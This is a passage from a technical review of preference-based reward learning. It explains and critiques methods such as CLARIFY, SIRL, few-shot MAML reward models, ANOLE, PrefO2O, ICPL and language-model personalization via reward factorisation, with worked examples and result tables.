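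CLARIFY, the method that Mu and colleagues propose, learns from these refusals, which the 2017 method discarded. Its first loss pulls two segments together if the person couldn't choose between them and pushes them apart if the person could. On its own, this loss overfits when there are few answers, and it ignores which segment was better. A second loss therefore combines two answered pairs. If $z_+$ and $z_-$ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected segments in one pair, and $z'_+$ and $z'_-$ those in the other, it minimises

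$$\lVert z_+ - z'_+ \rVert + \lVert z_- - z'_- \rVert - \lVert z_+ - z'_- \rVert - \lVert z'_+ - z_- \rVert.$$

Contrastive training groups winners with winners and losers with losers. A thousand clear answers can form 499,500 combinations of two, but these contain no more human judgement than the original thousand. Some combinations are also misleading. If one pair has segments worth 0.9 and 0.5 and the other has segments worth 0.4 and 0, the loss pulls 0.9 towards 0.4 and pushes 0.4 away from 0.5. These errors can average out over many pairs, and in a small test with 1,000 random numbers the loss did arrange high and low values in a smooth order.

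CLARIFY uses the embedding to choose pairs that people can tell apart, and doesn't feed it to the reward model. From earlier answers, it estimates at which distances in the embedding people usually give a clear answer. It then favours new pairs at those distances and selects among them by disagreement. The scripted teacher gave a clear answer to 76% of CLARIFY's questions about turning a dial, compared with 32% for OPRL, which selects pairs by disagreement alone.

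The table shows success rates on sweeping an object into a target area, with 1,000 scripted answers.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| CLARIFY without either contrastive loss | 40.0% |
| CLARIFY with only the loss that combines pairs | 62.2% |
| CLARIFY with both losses | 68.0% |
| OPRL, which has no encoder | 61.0% |

The contrastive losses added 28 points to CLARIFY, but it led the simpler OPRL by only 7 points. Across all seven Meta-World tasks, CLARIFY averaged 58% and OPRL 46%.

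Mu and colleagues also varied the number of answers. On the dial task, CLARIFY reached 59.5% with 100 answers, while the comparison method needed 2,000 to reach 59.0%. On the sweeping task, CLARIFY did better with 500 answers than the comparison method did with 2,000. CLARIFY needed far fewer answers in both cases, but the identity of the comparison method is unclear. Mu and colleagues label it a plain reward model, yet its results with 1,000 answers match those they report elsewhere for OPRL.

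In a test on Walker-walk with 100 human answers per run, CLARIFY earned an average return of 421 over three runs and OPRL earned 266, also over three runs. People could answer 63% of CLARIFY's questions and 53% of OPRL's. However, these people were the researchers themselves, following written criteria for good walking.

### Contrasts from judgements of similarity

Preference labels reflect both which features matter and what a person wants from them. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ask about the features separately. A person watches three trajectories and picks the two most alike. One user may want a cup near a laptop and another may want it far away, but both should notice when two trajectories differ in that distance. An encoder trained on these answers can therefore serve both users.

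The triplet loss needs an anchor, which the question doesn't provide, so SIRL applies the loss twice, using each of the two similar trajectories as the anchor. It then freezes the encoder and trains a reward model on ordinary comparisons, with the six-number embedding as input.

Bobu and colleagues first simulated the answers for a small grid world and a robot arm. Each arm trajectory consists of 2,037 numbers, but the simulated preferences depended on only four features, such as the distance to the table and whether the cup was upright. With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL's reward models predicted new preferences better than the other methods' models did in both settings. With 100, SIRL predicted preferences about the arm no better than chance unless it also pretrained the encoder on unlabelled trajectories.

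The baselines included encoders trained on the same number of preference labels, either all from one simulated person or split among 10 or 50. These encoders often did worse than one with random weights. Bobu and colleagues suggest that preference labels can teach an encoder features that only happen to correlate with the right answers, and that correcting such an encoder is harder than starting from scratch.

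Ten people, most with a technical background, then took part in a study with the arm and two features, its distance from the table and from the laptop. Each person answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions. The encoder learned from all 1,000 similarity answers, and each person's reward model learned from 70 of that person's preference answers. SIRL's embedding predicted the two features about twice as well as the encoder with random weights. It also predicted people's preferences significantly better, including those of a person whose similarity answers the encoder hadn't seen. But the improvement was much smaller than in simulation.

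Some participants found it hard to weigh the two features against each other. If one trajectory matches the anchor's distance from the table and another matches its distance from the laptop, the answer depends on which feature the person considers more important. Answers to similarity questions can therefore reflect the preferences the questions were meant to exclude.

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, argue that researchers should make agreement between a robot's representation and a person's an explicit goal, instead of expecting it to follow from learning the task. *What Matters to You?* (2023) applies this idea to camera images and defines an encoder as well aligned when it agrees with a person about which videos in a triplet are more alike. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) also works with images but uses preference feedback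 to align the encoder. It notes that earlier methods, including SIRL, relied on hand-made features or on simple inputs such as positions.

### Contrasts from people's own exploration

People also reveal what they notice by trying out a robot's options. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) introduced CLEA, a method that uses this exploration as training data. In the study, 25 people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that finds lost items. Each signal combined a video on the robot's screen, a sound and a head movement to tell the user, for example, that the robot was searching.

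The interface showed up to 100 options at a time. The program recorded the options a participant tried on the robot as explored and treated the rest as ignored. It then formed triplets from two explored options and one ignored option, or from one explored and two ignored. Participants tried about 73 options each, taking about 9 seconds per option, and did not have to answer separate labelling questions.

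To test the embeddings, Dennler and colleagues had another 42 people each make ten rankings of five behaviours. They split each person's rankings into 100 pairs and trained a linear reward model on them. They measured how closely the model's weights pointed towards the person's favourite behaviour, where 1 is perfect, and averaged this over the 100 pairs. A higher average means the model found the preference more accurately or after fewer pairs.

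The same encoders without the contrastive loss provide a direct comparison. An autoencoder learns to compress a behaviour into an embedding and rebuild it, and a variational autoencoder also keeps the embeddings close to a standard distribution. The table shows the published results, averaged over embeddings of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 numbers.

| Encoder | Video | Sound | Head movement |
|---|---|---|---|
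| Autoencoder | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Autoencoder with CLEA | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Variational autoencoder with CLEA | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The contrastive loss helped with videos and sounds but not with head movements. Dennler and colleagues explain that gestures of fear and excitement use similar joint angles but mean very different things. Training an encoder to reconstruct movements pulls such gestures together in the embedding, while training with CLEA is meant to separate them. CLEA without an autoencoder did better than the alternatives on head movements when the embedding had only eight dimensions. In a separate test with larger reward models, no encoder predicted rankings of head movements significantly better than the others, and one with random weights was among the best.

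CLEA requires a large library of behaviours that people can judge at a glance, and users curious enough to try them. People who already know a robot well may not explore. The 25 participants spent about four and a half hours exploring in total, but little of this was extra work because they were also designing their own signals.

### What the representation costs and leaves out

SIRL replaces some comparisons with similarity questions. A similarity answer has three possible values, so it carries at most 1.58 bits for three trajectories, about as much per trajectory as an ordinary comparison. Whether SIRL saves effort depends on how often developers reuse the encoder. Suppose 1,000 similarity answers reduce the comparisons needed for each new preference from 170 to 70. Developers would then have to reuse the encoder for ten preferences to make up for the 1,000 answers. If the reduction were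 from 700 to 70, two preferences would be enough.

The study with ten people can't show which case is more realistic, because it gave both encoders the same 70 comparisons and measured how accurate the predictions were, not how many more comparisons the random encoder would have needed to catch up. Dennler and colleagues also didn't compare exploration with similarity questions, so it is unclear which produces a better encoder for the same amount of human time.

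A frozen encoder can also remove information that a later user needs. Suppose an encoder has learned only about the table and the laptop, and two trajectories differ only in whether the cup passes close to someone's face. If both have the embedding (1, 0.5), every reward model that uses the embedding gives them the same score and predicts that the user will prefer either one with probability 0.5. The loss on that pair stays at 0.693 however many comparisons the user makes. Contrastive training can cause this problem, because it pulls together trajectories that earlier users said were alike.

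The test with a new person in the SIRL study didn't cover this case, since every participant's assigned preference concerned the table, the laptop or both. Outside a study, one warning sign is a reward model that can't fit a person's answers even though they are consistent. Collecting more comparisons with the same embedding won't help. The developer has to give the reward model access to the original input again or retrain the encoder, and either can require many new labels.

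## How can earlier tasks make a new task learnable from a few comparisons?

Instead of a frozen encoder, few-shot preference learning carries over a whole reward model and lets every weight in it change. Hejna and Sadigh use earlier tasks to find starting weights from which a small number of comparisons leads to a good reward model for a new task. Their method has five steps:

1. A program collects clips from earlier tasks and labels pairs of them. If rewards for those tasks exist, the clip with the higher sum wins. If only trained policies exist, the program can prefer clips from the task's own policy to clips from another task's policy.
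2. Meta-learning turns these comparisons into starting weights for the reward model.
3. On the new task, the agent acts and a person answers a few questions, which the program picks by the disagreement between three reward models.
4. The program resets the reward model to its starting weights and adapts it to all the answers given so far.
5. The policy trains on the adapted reward with soft actor-critic, the algorithm in PEBBLE. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat.

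### How MAML finds the starting weights

Step 2 uses model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. It consists of two nested updates. The inner update starts from the shared weights $\psi$ and takes a gradient step on the comparisons $\mathcal{D}_i$ from one earlier task:

$$\psi_i' = \psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}(\psi, \mathcal{D}_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. The outer update then changes the shared weights to lower the loss that remains after the inner step, added up over the earlier tasks:

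$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi \sum_i \mathcal{L}(\psi_i', \mathcal{D}_i)$$

The outer gradient passes through the inner update, so it measures how changing the starting weights would change what the model learns from a few comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh process four tasks at a time, with 32 comparisons for the inner update and 32 for the outer one.

A small reward model shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose it gives a clip the reward $w\,(u \cdot x)$, where $x$ holds two features, which might be how close the gripper is to a handle and how fast the arm moves. The vector $u$ determines which features count, and the number $w$ determines whether they count for or against a clip. At the start $w$ is 0, so the model gives each clip in a pair a 0.5 chance of being preferred. A person then prefers a clip whose features differ from the other clip's by $(1, -1)$. The table shows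 one inner update with a step size of 2, for two values of $u$.

| | $u = (1, 0)$ | $u = (0.5, 0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Difference that the model sees, $u \cdot (1, -1)$ | 1 | 0 |
| New value of $w$ | $2 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 1$ | $2 \times 0.5 \times 0 = 0$ |
| Predicted probability of the person's choice | 0.731 | 0.5 |

With $u = (1, 0)$, the model learns from a single answer that the person wants the gripper near the handle. It learns nothing from that answer if $u = (0.5, 0.5)$, because the two feature differences cancel. The update doesn't change $u$ either, because the gradient for $u$ is proportional to $w$, which is 0.

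The outer update can move $u$ from the second value to the first. Suppose the gripper should be near the handle in one earlier task and far from it in another. In the first task, the preferred clip differs by $(1, -1)$ in the inner comparison and by $(1, 0)$ in the outer one. In the second task, the signs are reversed. Starting from $u = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $w = 0$, the inner step changes nothing and the outer prediction stays at 0.5. The inner step would have been useful if $u$ had a larger first entry and a smaller second entry, so the outer gradient moves $u$ in that direction. Each task contributes a change of $(0.25, -0.25)$, so with an outer step size of 1, $u$ becomes $(1, 0)$. The two tasks' changes to $w$ cancel, so $w$ stays at 0.

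An ordinary reward model trained on both tasks together would learn nothing from these answers, because they contradict each other. MAML learns that the distance to the handle matters, and a single answer on a new task can then determine whether closer or farther is better.

### One twentieth of the answers on six new tasks

Hejna and Sadigh trained the starting weights on ten Meta-World tasks and tested them on six others, with a scripted teacher and five runs each. Their method used one twentieth as many answers as PEBBLE had used in its original experiments.

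| New task | Answers with few-shot learning | Answers in the original PEBBLE experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Window Close | 200 | 4,000 |
| Door Close | 200 | 4,000 |
| Door Unlock | 500 | 10,000 |
| Button Press | 500 | 10,000 |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 50,000 |

The few-shot method solved almost all of the tasks nearly every time. On every task except Button Press, it eventually matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. PEBBLE learned no useful policy from the smaller number of answers, and with its original number it did no better than the few-shot method. Hejna and Sadigh ran PEBBLE without its exploration phase, which they say made little difference on robot-arm tasks. On Window Close, Door Unlock and Sweep Into, the few-shot method did nearly as well with half the answers listed in the table.

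A baseline called Init shows the effect of the reset in step 4. It also began with the meta-learned weights, but after each round of questions it continued training from its current weights instead of returning to the meta-learned ones. Init generally beat PEBBLE and did worse than the full method. MAML prepares the model to learn quickly from the meta-learned weights, and a model that has already adapted to 50 answers about clumsy early behaviour no longer has those weights. Resetting lets the reward model learn from all the answers, old and new, starting from the weights that MAML prepared.

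The method also worked for a goal that no single image could show. After training on ten running speeds, a simulated cheetah learned an eleventh, 1.5 metres per second, from about 100 scripted answers. PEBBLE did much worse even with 1,000 answers. Init did almost as well as the full method, so most of the benefit on this simpler family of tasks came from the starting weights.

### The 1.5 million answers that came before

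According to the appendix to Hejna and Sadigh's paper, each of the ten earlier tasks had 25 variations, with objects and targets in different places, and each variation had 6,000 labelled pairs. That makes 1.5 million comparisons, about 300 times the 4,900 answers on all six new tasks together.

A program labelled all of these pairs, so they took no human time. At four seconds each, people would need about 1,670 hours to label them. The six new tasks together needed 93,100 fewer answers than PEBBLE originally used, or about 15,500 fewer per task. At that rate, it would take about 97 new tasks to save as many answers as the earlier tasks used.

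The program could label the pairs because Meta-World comes with a reward function for every task. It also comes with hand-written policies that solve the tasks, which Hejna and Sadigh used to produce the clips. Someone therefore had to write reward functions for the earlier tasks, which learning from preferences is supposed to make unnecessary. This is reasonable for a developer who has already built many tasks in simulation, but less so for one who starts with a new robot and no rewards. In *PEARL*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2023) consider the need for millions of earlier labels impractical in many situations.

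### What happened when people answered

For the trials with people, Hejna and Sadigh reduced the budget to between 36 and 100 questions per policy. One person, who knew both preference learning and the benchmarks, answered the questions for four tasks. Two were simple movements to a hidden target, and two were closing a window and closing a door. On each task, the person trained four policies side by side, two with each method, in 22 minutes to an hour, including waiting time.

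Many of the questions were too hard to answer because the pairs with the most disagreement among the reward models often looked identical to a person, such as two clips in which the arm's joints differed slightly. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip questions, though skipped questions still counted towards the budget. For the window and door tasks, they also drew the first half of the questions at random.

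The meta-learned reward model made the later questions easier to answer, because it led the agent to move towards the objects early on. Near the end of training on Window Close, the person using the few-shot method had to choose between a closed window and an open one, while with PEBBLE they had to compare two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. On both the window and door tasks, the person skipped fewer questions and made fewer mistakes with the few-shot method. PEBBLE failed completely at closing the window, though it made some progress on the door.

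Four people then each trained a two-jointed arm to reach a hidden target, using 48 answers per policy. The few-shot method beat PEBBLE for all four. Its results declined only when a person's answers agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time. A few wrong answers matter more in a set of 48 than in a set of 5,000, and starting weights that adapt quickly will also fit those wrong answers quickly.

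Hejna and Sadigh also transferred policies from simulation to a Franka Panda, a seven-joint robot arm. The table gives the average final distance from two unseen targets for each task.

| Task | Few-shot learning | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first target | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
| Reaching, second target | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
| Pushing a block, first target | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Pushing a block, second target | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

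The few-shot method came closer every time, but its average distance still exceeded the researchers' own success threshold of 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing. The first pushing result also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.5 cm. A program had answered the questions in simulation, 200 for reaching and 2,000 for pushing, so the robot trial tested the transfer to real hardware but not the use of human answers.

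### ANOLE: choosing among policies that already exist

Even after the reward model has been adapted using a few answers, the agent still has to learn the new task by trial and error. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, avoid this by adapting the policy directly. Their method, ANOLE, trains one policy on many tasks and gives it an extra input $z$, a list of five numbers that describes the task. One value of $z$ might make a four-legged robot walk north and another make it walk east. ANOLE also trains a model to predict which of two clips would be preferred under each value of $z$.

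On a new task, the program draws a set of candidates for $z$, and a person compares clips. The policy then uses the candidate that conflicts with the fewest of the person's answers, with no further training.

If every answer were correct, ten questions could narrow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ candidates down to one by halving them each time. But a single wrong answer would then rule out the right candidate. ANOLE therefore treats the problem as a game of twenty questions in which the other player may lie a limited number of times, which mathematicians know as the Rényi–Ulam game. It gives each candidate a weight called Berlekamp's volume. After $k$ of $K$ questions, a candidate that has contradicted $e$ answers has the weight

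$$\text{vol} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{E-e} \binom{K-k}{\ell},$$

where $E$ is the number of wrong answers that the method should tolerate. The weight counts the ways in which the remaining answers could turn out without the candidate exceeding that limit.

Ren and colleagues set $K$ to 10 and $E$ to 2. Every candidate then starts with a weight of $1 + 10 + 45 = 56$. If the first answer agrees with the candidate, the weight becomes $1 + 9 + 36 = 46$. If the answer contradicts it, the weight falls to $1 + 9 = 10$, so the candidate becomes less likely but is not ruled out. For each question, the program looks at 100 pairs of clips and chooses the one that splits the total weight most evenly. Because the method tolerates two wrong answers, ten answers can separate only $1{,}024/56$, or 18, candidate tasks instead of 1,024.

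Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six simulated walking and running tasks, with ten scripted answers per task and a 20% chance that each was wrong. It did much better than a simple binary search, which drops a candidate as soon as one answer contradicts it. The two did equally well when all the answers were correct. ANOLE also got worse as errors became more common, partly because ten answers with a 20% error rate contain more than two mistakes about a third of the time.

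In a trial on three of the tasks, people answered 6.2% of the questions wrongly. At that rate, a set of ten answers would contain more than two mistakes about 2% of the time. The trial made judging easy, because it reduced each clip to a path on a flat map and showed the assigned direction next to it. It also didn't compare ANOLE with another way of choosing questions, so it shows that people can use the method but not that its tolerance for errors helped them.

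ANOLE needs fewer answers than the reward model of Hejna and Sadigh because the answers only need to select a behaviour that already exists. In the main experiments, the policy had full access to the true rewards while it learned the earlier tasks. ANOLE also draws candidates only from around those tasks, so a robot that has learned to walk in various directions can be asked to walk in another direction, but not to do a backflip. It also cannot handle changes in how the environment works, such as a heavier robot or a slippery floor.

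### What does "zero-shot" leave out?

Zero-shot methods ask for no human answers on the new task. PEARL, the method by Liu and colleagues, copies answers from an old task instead. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching one set of items with another at the lowest cost. Clips from two different tasks are hard to compare directly, so PEARL looks for a matching that preserves the distances within each task:

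$$\min_T \sum_{i,i',j,j'} \left| d_s(x_i, x_{i'}) - d_t(y_j, y_{j'}) \right|^2 T_{ij} T_{i'j'}$$

Here $x$ stands for the old clips and $y$ for the new ones. The functions $d_s$ and $d_t$ measure distance within each task, and $T_{ij}$ is how strongly old clip $i$ matches new clip $j$. Suppose three old clips lie at 0, 1 and 4 on a line and three new ones at 10, 11 and 14. Matching them in order keeps every distance the same. If people preferred the old clip at 4 to the one at 0, PEARL labels the new clip at 14 as better than the one at 10.

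Distances alone don't always show which end is better. If the old clips lay at 0, 2 and 4 and the new ones at 10, 12 and 14, matching them in reverse order would fit equally well, and the copied preference could favor the worse clip. Liu and colleagues expect some copied preferences to be wrong, so their reward model also estimates how uncertain each reward is.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, build on PEARL with a method that learns what old and new tasks have in common before it matches them. It first trains an encoder, a reward model and a variational autoencoder on human answers about old tasks. The autoencoder represents the difference between the two clips in a pair, so the method can match whole pairs instead of single clips. On the new task, the process continues as follows:

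1. The agent acts, starting with the reward model from the old tasks, and the program forms pairs of new clips.
2. Optimal transport matches each new pair with old pairs, which vote on its label. If old pairs with 90% of the matching weight favoured their first clip, the new pair gets the same label.
3. The program gives the label a confidence, which is the share of the vote multiplied by a measure of how familiar the pair is to the autoencoder. A pair that the autoencoder reconstructs as well as an average old pair has a familiarity of $e^{-1} = 0.37$, so its confidence is $0.9 \times 0.37 = 0.33$.
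4. The reward model trains on the new labels in proportion to their confidence, and the policy trains on the reward model as in PEBBLE.

"Zero-shot" here means only that people answer no questions about the new task. They still had to answer 100 questions about each old task, and most experiments used two or three old tasks, for a total of 200 or 300 answers. At four seconds each, 300 answers take 20 minutes. The agent still has to learn the new task by trial and error, although the encoder and reward model from the old tasks speed up the early stages. The old tasks also have to be related to the new one. In the Meta-World tests, for example, the old tasks for opening a door came from a group that included closing a drawer, pressing a button and closing a window.

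Wang and colleagues report that, under these conditions, PrefO2O matched or beat training on answers from the true reward, over five runs per task. It also beat PEARL and RL-VLM-F, which gets its labels from a vision-language model. When the old answers came from a different robot, PrefO2O's results fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. On a physical Kinova arm, policies trained in simulation stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 for PEARL, and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10, compared with 1 for PEARL. These success rates are uncertain with only ten attempts per task, but the gaps between the two methods are large.

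The few-shot method of Hejna and Sadigh did badly in this comparison, even with 100 human answers on the new task. But its starting weights came from the same two or three old tasks with 100 answers each, instead of 1.5 million scripted ones. Wang and colleagues say the original method needs roughly ten thousand labels, far below the number in the appendix. Their result shows that MAML needs a lot of earlier data, but not how the two methods compare when that data exists.

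Wang and colleagues compared PrefO2O's representation with three measurable qualities to find out what it had carried over. Preferred clips tended to show faster progress towards the object, a more direct path and smoother movement, with the strongest link for progress. People want these qualities in many tasks, so copying them makes sense. But if the new task were to keep the arm away from a hot pan, the copied labels could reward the wrong behaviour, and no person would have answered a question that revealed the mistake.

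### Language models as a store of earlier knowledge

A language model has already read a great deal about robots, physics and programming, including code for reward functions. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *ICPL*, use this knowledge in place of comparisons from earlier tasks. Their method, in-context preference learning, works in rounds:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment, then writes six different reward functions as code.
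2. Reinforcement learning trains one agent on each function, and the program makes a video of each agent.
3. A person picks the best and the worst video.
4. The language model receives the code behind both videos, a record of how the parts of each reward changed during training, and a summary of what changed between earlier winners. It then writes six new functions.

The language model learns only from the text in its prompt, so its weights never change. In each of the five rounds, finding the best of six videos takes 5 comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes 4. Choosing among the five winners at the end takes another 4, for a total of 49 comparisons.

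Yu and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated tasks. The table shows four of them, each scored on its own scale, where higher is better. Each figure is the best result from five experiments. The row without feedback shows the best of 30 reward functions that the language model wrote without learning from any choices.

| Method | Comparisons | Ant | Humanoid | Shadow Hand | Allegro Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
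| PEBBLE | 49 | 5.99 | 3.67 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PEBBLE | 15,000 | 8.54 | 6.16 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Language model without feedback | – | 9.35 | 8.31 | 9.48 | 23.88 |
| In-context learning, scripted choices | 49 | 12.04 | 9.23 | 13.23 | 25.03 |
| In-context learning, human choices | 49 | 11.14 | 8.39 | 10.74 | 24.13 |

Most of the lead over PEBBLE existed before any feedback. The language model could already write a working reward for turning an object in a robot hand, whereas PEBBLE failed with 15,000 answers. Scripted choices improved the results further on all four tasks. Human choices helped clearly on Ant and a little on Shadow Hand, but on the other two tasks the gain was much smaller than the variation between experiments. The row without feedback somewhat overstates the language model's performance, because someone has to pick the best of the 30 functions, which would take a person 29 comparisons.

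These are well-known benchmark tasks, so the language model may have seen similar reward code during its training. A new task, making a simulated person jump like a real human, is a better test of what human feedback adds. The agents often lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which got them off the ground but looked wrong. In the first round, a volunteer instead chose an agent that tried to jump with both legs but didn't leave the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the agent bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred the result to the best one produced without feedback. They all compared the same two videos, however, so the vote is better evidence about these two agents than about how reliably the method works.

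Collecting the 49 answers takes a lot of computing and time, because every round trains six agents from scratch and people wait several hours before they can answer again. The method also needs the environment's code, and it works only if a video shows whether the agent did well. Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a robot dog follows random commands, because viewers couldn't tell whether it had obeyed.

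As in ANOLE, a policy that already covers many behaviours removes the wait. Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, train a four-legged robot to walk at any speed and body angle within a range and with any of three gaits, all described by five numbers. For an instruction such as "happy", a language model proposes several sets of numbers, a person ranks the resulting walks, and a program adjusts the numbers to fit the ranking. The language model narrows the search to plausible walks, and the ranking adds details that are hard to put into words. In simulation, with as few as four queries, the squared error against an expert's chosen numbers was 0.223, compared with 0.455 when the person ranked random walks and 0.821 when the language model chose the numbers alone.

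### When earlier tasks mislead

Earlier tasks help only if they trained the model to use features that matter in the new one. In the small example, $u = (1, 0)$ let the model quickly learn about the distance to the handle. If the new task depends only on the second feature, speed, two clips might differ by $(0, 1)$. $u$ gives both clips the same value, so the model learns nothing from the first answer. Unlike a frozen encoder, $u$ can still change once other answers have moved $w$ away from 0, but the model then has to learn the feature from the new answers. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better for a task far outside the earlier ones, but they didn't test how far outside it has to be.

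Starting weights can also contain a preference that is too strong. In the door-closing trial with a person, the earlier tasks had taught the reward model to favour grasping the handle first. But the agent could also close the door by slamming its arm into it, which is probably why PEBBLE made progress there without any earlier data. Hejna and Sadigh call this over-regularisation, meaning that the earlier tasks restrict the reward model more than the new task requires.

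The small model shows how such a preference is hard to correct. Suppose the earlier tasks had left $w$ at −3 instead of 0, with $u$ fixed at $(1, 0)$. The model would then give the person's choice in the first example a probability of only 0.047. One update with the same step size would raise $w$ to −1.09 and the probability to 0.25, so the model would still predict the wrong choice. When $w$ started at 0, one answer was enough to make the prediction correct.

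A developer can't always see this from the policy's score, because a new task may have no true reward from which to compute one. A reward model that fits the person's answers poorly gives some warning. Hejna and Sadigh adapt the model for at most 40 steps, and if it still gets fewer than 95% of the answers right, they switch to ordinary training. Zero-shot methods don't have this check, since they collect no answers on the new task. PrefO2O can detect pairs that look unfamiliar, but not familiar-looking pairs on which people would now choose differently.

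More varied earlier data should make gaps less common. *Robometer* (2026), a robot reward model built on a vision-language model, learns from comparisons of whole trajectories across many tasks and types of robot. It predicts progress at every frame of a video and whether the task succeeded, and when given two videos, it also predicts which shows the task performed better. The comparisons include failed attempts, which matter because a reward model trained only on successes has little basis for recognising a new way to fail.

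## How few comparisons can fit a model to a new person?

Researchers also use meta-learning to fit language models to individuals. They treat each person as a task, with the people in the training data as the earlier tasks, and a new person gives about 4 to 50 answers.

### Why one reward model averages over disagreement

Ordinary preference training pools everyone's comparisons. If 60% of people prefer a detailed answer to a brief one, the Bradley–Terry model fits their choices best when the detailed answer's reward is higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. A language model trained on that reward will favour detailed answers for everyone, including the 40% who prefer brief ones. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of 0.41 more precise but doesn't help the minority.

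In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), 20 people compared the same 600 pairs of app screens designed by language models. Two people chose the same screen 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for coin tosses. About three quarters of the choices were mild preferences, which matched the majority's choice 67% of the time. Strong preferences matched it 78% of the time. A shared model that always predicted the majority's choice would therefore be right about 70% of the time.

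Thirteen participants explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. They often mentioned the same properties, such as a light or dark theme, but differed in which option they preferred or how much they cared. This supports describing a person by the weights they give to shared properties.

To learn from such differences, a dataset has to record who gave each answer. Training can then simulate meeting a new person by giving the model some of one person's answers and adjusting it to predict the rest. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) point out in *FSPO* that four answers can distinguish at most 16 kinds of people. Most of what the model knows about a new person therefore has to come from the people it was trained on.

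### Reward factorisation: a person as a short list of weights

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, propose a method called PReF, which writes the reward of person $i$ as a weighted sum:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_i^j \, \phi^j(x,y)$$

Everyone shares the same base rewards $\phi^j$, but each person has their own weights $\lambda_i^j$. PReF learns the base rewards from data, whereas CRED uses a similar sum with features listed by hand.

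Suppose there are two base rewards, one for detail and one for formality, and a new person's current weights are (0.2, 0.6). The first answer scores 1 higher than the second on detail and 0.5 lower on formality, so the difference is (1, −0.5). The weighted difference is $0.2 \times 1 - 0.6 \times 0.5 = -0.1$, and the predicted probability that the person prefers the first answer is $\text{logistic}(-0.1) = 0.475$.

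The person picks the first answer. One gradient step of size 1 multiplies the difference between the answers by the prediction error, $1 - 0.475 = 0.525$, and adds the result to the weights. The weights become (0.725, 0.338), and the prediction for the same pair rises to 0.636. Both weights change because the answers differed in both respects, and a single choice can't show which difference mattered to the person.

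To reduce this uncertainty, PReF finds the direction in which the weights are most uncertain and generates two answers that differ in that direction for its next question. The first question gave no information about pairs whose difference is (0.5, 1), which is at right angles to (1, −0.5). The model therefore still gives such a pair its original probability of 0.668. In one test, 15 questions chosen by PReF worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

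Learning the base rewards is harder because the model has to learn them and the weights together. Doubling every base reward and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged, so training can drift towards extreme values. Shenfeld and colleagues use singular value decomposition to find the main patterns in a table of people and pairs, start training from those patterns, and penalise large weights. The table is useful only if several people have judged the same pairs, which is rare in existing datasets, so the researchers used language models to simulate people in most experiments.

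One such dataset contains 84 simulated people, each with two traits, such as a taste for concise or humorous answers. New simulated people preferred PReF's answers to those of the unpersonalised model 77% of the time after 5 questions, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. A separate reward model for each person needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full performance.

Shenfeld and colleagues then tested the base rewards from this dataset on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. The volunteers preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. The paper's abstract mentions 10 answers per person, but each volunteer gave 15 before the evaluation began. Some volunteers almost always preferred the personalised answer, while others were close to indifferent.

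*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighted sum but requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so it needs a separate base reward for brevity to model a person who dislikes detail. It starts from an existing reward model that represents each answer by 4,096 numbers, and learns to reduce these to a few base rewards. For a new person, it fits only the weights, and fewer weights require fewer answers under the bound by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao.

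In a simulation with 1,000 people for training and 1,000 new ones, LoRe used nine comparisons from each new person. It predicted their other choices with 93.3% accuracy when tastes varied most, compared with 86.4% for one shared reward model. When tastes were most alike, the figures were 96.1% and 93.1%. However, the simulation suited LoRe because each person's taste was a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes, and each comparison was between the person's favourite and least favourite of eight responses.

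### Latent-variable models: an encoder infers the person

Variational preference learning (VPL), which *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced, doesn't fit weights to a new person. An encoder reads several of the person's earlier choices, as *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) explains, and summarises them as a list of numbers $z$. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input:

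$$P[y^+ \succ y^- \mid x, z] = \text{logistic}\left(r(x, y^+, z) - r(x, y^-, z)\right)$$

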